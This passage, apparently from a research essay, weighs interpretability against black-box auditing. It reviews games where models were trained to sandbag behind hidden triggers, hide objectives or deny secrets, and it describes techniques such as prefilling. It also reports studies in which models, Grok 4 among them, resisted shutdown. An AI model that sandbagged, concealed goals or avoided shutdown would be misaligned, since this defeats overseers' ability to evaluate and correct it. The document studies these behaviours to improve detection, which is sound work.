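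In 2025, Potts suggested that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. They should also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will begin to fail as the stakes rise. This argument is stronger now if models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

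Insurance is a reason to fund the methods, but it is not evidence that any of them will work. Five variations on sparse dictionary learning offer little insurance, because one false assumption could make them all fail. Probes, NLAs, parameter decomposition and the study of neurons share fewer assumptions, so a mixture of them offers more. If they all failed, that would also be much stronger evidence against the interpretability program.

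The argument also depends on how much funding the research gets. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let some mechanistic research continue, with a budget that reflects its results, and Nanda and colleagues don't want reverse-engineering to dominate the field. These positions are closer than their essays' titles suggest. A company can fund research into complete explanation while planning its safety measures as if that research will fail. It would be inconsistent only if it also relied on the research to justify releasing a model it could not otherwise show to be safe.

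## Tests that any interpretability method may attempt

Most of the failures so far have been failures of particular methods, so a defender of interpretability can blame the method. To test interpretability as a whole, testers would choose a problem whose answer they know and let one team work on it with any method that uses the model's internals. A second team would work on the same problem for the same time using only black-box methods.

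Three conditions rule out excuses for failing such a test. First, the testers know the answer, so a team that finds nothing can't say there was nothing to find. Testers usually arrange this by training an unusual behaviour into a model without telling the teams what it is. Second, the teams can choose any method, so those that fail can't blame a requirement to use SAEs instead of, say, studying neurons. They can still say that nobody has invented the right method yet, which no test can rule out. Third, a black-box team, which can only question the model, attempts the same problem. If it succeeds, the interpretability team can't call the problem insoluble. The black-box team also guards against false success, because finding a hidden behaviour doesn't count in favour of interpretability if a few hours of ordinary questions would have revealed it.

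*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Here, that would mean a team commits to an answer before seeing the solution, others using the same method reach the same answer, and the answer predicts what the model does on new inputs. None of the main tests so far meets all three conditions.

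### Games with human auditors

The hidden objective that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped auditors find came from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game detected it. But according to Anthropic, nobody had found this objective without seeing the model's training data until NLAs, so the three teams must have had that data. Searching training data is neither a black-box method nor a way of reading internals, so their success doesn't show how much the internals added. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so a team could not lose by being too suspicious.

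*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

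The blue team got one of five models right, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging. It was 95% confident that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, but Yew was a small, honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

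Linear probes for deception did better. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, across many tasks. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the probe for the other sandbagging model did not work. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, so internal access provided correct evidence about one of the two models without changing the team's conclusion. Because a single team tried every method, the game doesn't show how well a separate black-box team would have done.

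In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and it got two right. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a test question restored its full ability, and in later experiments this kind of training did the same for the other sandbagger. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer technique, which trains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but nobody has yet compared the technique with other auditing methods. Both techniques require access to the weights but not an understanding of them, so their successes should not count as successes for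 interpretability.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared interpretability tools with black-box methods more directly. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in a simple code, and the third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with or without the output of one tool.

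When the auditor asked about the secret directly, black-box tools worked best. One is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a similar trick, in which the model writes the user's next message, led to the right answer over 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but almost nothing worked for the secret word.

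SAEs and the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, did better than the transcript alone in the two easier settings but worse than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which would leave little trace of the secret in the activations. Reading the model's internals helped more clearly when the model was answering ordinary questions and so had to use the secret.

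In an earlier version of the experiment, the internal tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models on too little unrelated text, which left traces of the secret throughout the activations. When they added ordinary conversations to the training data, most of that advantage disappeared.

### Automated audits

Human auditors are slow, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten possible behaviours after each run.

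With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts for black-box techniques such as prefilling, and raised this to 52–58%. The results for internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training.

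SAEs sometimes made a large difference. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the auditor's record from 1 success in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. In another case, the SAE produced latents about the format of programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the auditor didn't follow it up. Some of the internal tools' poor results may therefore be due to the auditor.

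The comparison was also slightly uneven in effort, because the auditor could steer the best black-box tools with hints about what to try, whereas the SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles ran on 50 fixed, general prompts. A fairer comparison would also let the auditor choose where to look inside the model.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how honestly a model explains itself, which most tests do not. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. Some learned to explain their rule correctly, others to give a false explanation, and the rest to give none. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

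They also proved a limit on what internals can add in such a test:

0 ≤ best accuracy with internals − best accuracy without ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the amount of information about the model's next decision that the internal tool adds to the examples and the model's explanation. If the explanation is honest and complete, I is zero, and even a perfect interpretability tool could not improve on predictions made without it.

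The table shows the share of new decisions that auditors predicted correctly. "Relevance patching" uses gradients inside the model to estimate how much each fact affected a decision. "Rule search" is a program with no access to the model's internals that tries possible rules of the right general form.

| Information for the auditor | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
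| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Rule search | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching beat the examples alone by about four to six points in every setting, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact mattered to the decision explained over half of the variation in the relevance scores, but almost none of the variation in the SAE scores. In two of the three SAE versions they tested, the scores depended more on which fact was scored than on whether it mattered.

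However, relevance patching beat the rule search by only about three points when explanations were absent or honest, and had no lead when they were false. The rule search had an unfair advantage because it assumed the right kind of rule, but its scores still show how much the apparent value of internals depends on the strength of the black-box method used for comparison. Relevance patching had a clearer lead in identifying which facts mattered. When models gave no explanation, it scored 78.4 out of 100 on this, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone.

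### Planted and natural behaviours

All of these tests use planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours by comparing their activations before and after finetuning. Even on the first few words of unrelated web pages, the difference revealed the subject of the finetuning. An auditor with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as one that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. This advantage depends on having the original model for comparison, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training.

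The training recipe can affect a test's result as much as the interpretability tool does. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used seven training recipes, then trained "student" models on the outputs of the original models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the students. The rate was also low, at 10.8%, when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. Adding unrelated text did not reliably make a quirk harder to find, so this remedy, which worked in the earlier experiments, does not guarantee realism.

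Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning.

The obvious remedy is to test the tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the experiment that Bazzani and Mossing cited as a poor result for NLAs. They collected odd behaviours from models' ordinary conversations and looked for causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The error occurred only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original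 names had evidently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that has known answers without planting anything. They gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions. Using predictors from other companies did not help, and neither did letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving how the tools were used. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the NLA's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

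Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt, so a tool that shows what the model is representing adds little. They let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Methods that trace or alter the computation might do better.

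They also re-examined the best-known discoveries made with NLAs, including the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to play these discoveries down. Guesses still need checking, and an NLA may help by showing which one to check first. But the discoveries are weaker evidence for interpretability if a model without internal access could have suggested them. Suppose someone had put the probability of such successes at 0.2 if the program were unsound for discovery, and now puts it at 0.4. The successes should then have raised their confidence that the program is sound for discovery from 0.56 to 0.66, rather than to 0.79.

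### Resistance to shutdown

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, editing the prompt also settled why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a setup from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The model's written reasoning and a clearer instruction were enough to explain the resistance, so access to the model's internals added nothing.

The results for other models are less clear-cut. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, across more than 100,000 trials, the behaviour of thirteen models depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after a clarification that shutdown took priority over its current task, and 2% of the time when the instruction took priority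 over everything else.

A successful change of prompt also doesn't fully explain the original behavior. The model may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have a strong tendency to finish tasks that only a very forceful instruction can override. Both would produce the same result in Gemini's case, but the second would be more worrying in a model that no one had instructed so forcefully. Distinguishing them would be a good problem for a method that reads a model's internals, since further changes to the prompt would probably reveal little more.

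Reading a model's reasoning also works only while the model writes it down. Lindsey's examples of recent Claude and GPT models suggest that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. *Pando* gives a rough idea of what could follow. Auditors who relied on explanations were 81.8% accurate when models explained themselves honestly and 76.4% accurate when models gave no explanation, while relevance patching stayed at about 79%. A black-box method that won a comparison in 2025 may therefore not win the same comparison on a later model.

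When a black-box team beats a team that reads the model's internals, the loss counts against interpretability only if the internals team tried hard to read what it needed and failed. The black-box win alone doesn't show that the internals are unreadable, just as getting the right time by asking someone doesn't show that you couldn't have read their watch.

### Results that would count against each aim

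The case for discovery would be seriously weakened if teams with access to model internals found no more than equally funded black-box teams, across many kinds of training and on natural behaviours. The results would have to include models that explain themselves badly or not at all, because people want access to internals for those models. The experiments on natural behaviours so far fit this pattern of no advantage, but they tested only tools that read activations. The NLA's success at finding the hidden objective and the probes that correctly pointed to Cedar support the case for discovery.

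Future tests would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 50% takes nearly 400 independent audits in each group. The 16 runs on each model in *AuditBench* are not independent, because a behaviour that is easy to find in one run is easy to find in the others.

Auditing games provide little evidence about whether complete explanation is possible, since a team can find a hidden objective without understanding the rest of the model. A better test would use a network whose algorithm the testers know, as in the experiments that trained SAEs on synthetic features. The teams should have to predict both the network's outputs and what happens when the testers change particular weights or activations, because a black-box team might predict the outputs well without explaining anything. It would be strong evidence against complete explanation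 if methods based on neurons, weights and activations all kept failing on small networks, or if the explanations grew as fast as the networks did.

SAEs and circuit tracing failed to recover rules with at most four conditions, which is a bad sign because few hidden computations could be simpler. But the SAEs were ready-made ones built for the original Gemma model, so the failure may be partly due to those particular SAEs.

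The most damaging mistake in verification is to confidently clear a dangerous model. The blue team did this with Cedar, although mainly on black-box evidence. Verification would look hopeless if red teams could repeatedly get such models past auditors who had full internal access, plenty of time and their choice of methods. Taylor and colleagues did not allow their red team to train models against tools that read internals, a rule that would not bind a real adversary.

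Success would prove much less. Even if auditors caught all 60 planted sandbaggers without accusing any innocent model, their true miss rate could still be nearly one in twenty, and a natural sandbagger might not resemble any of the 60.
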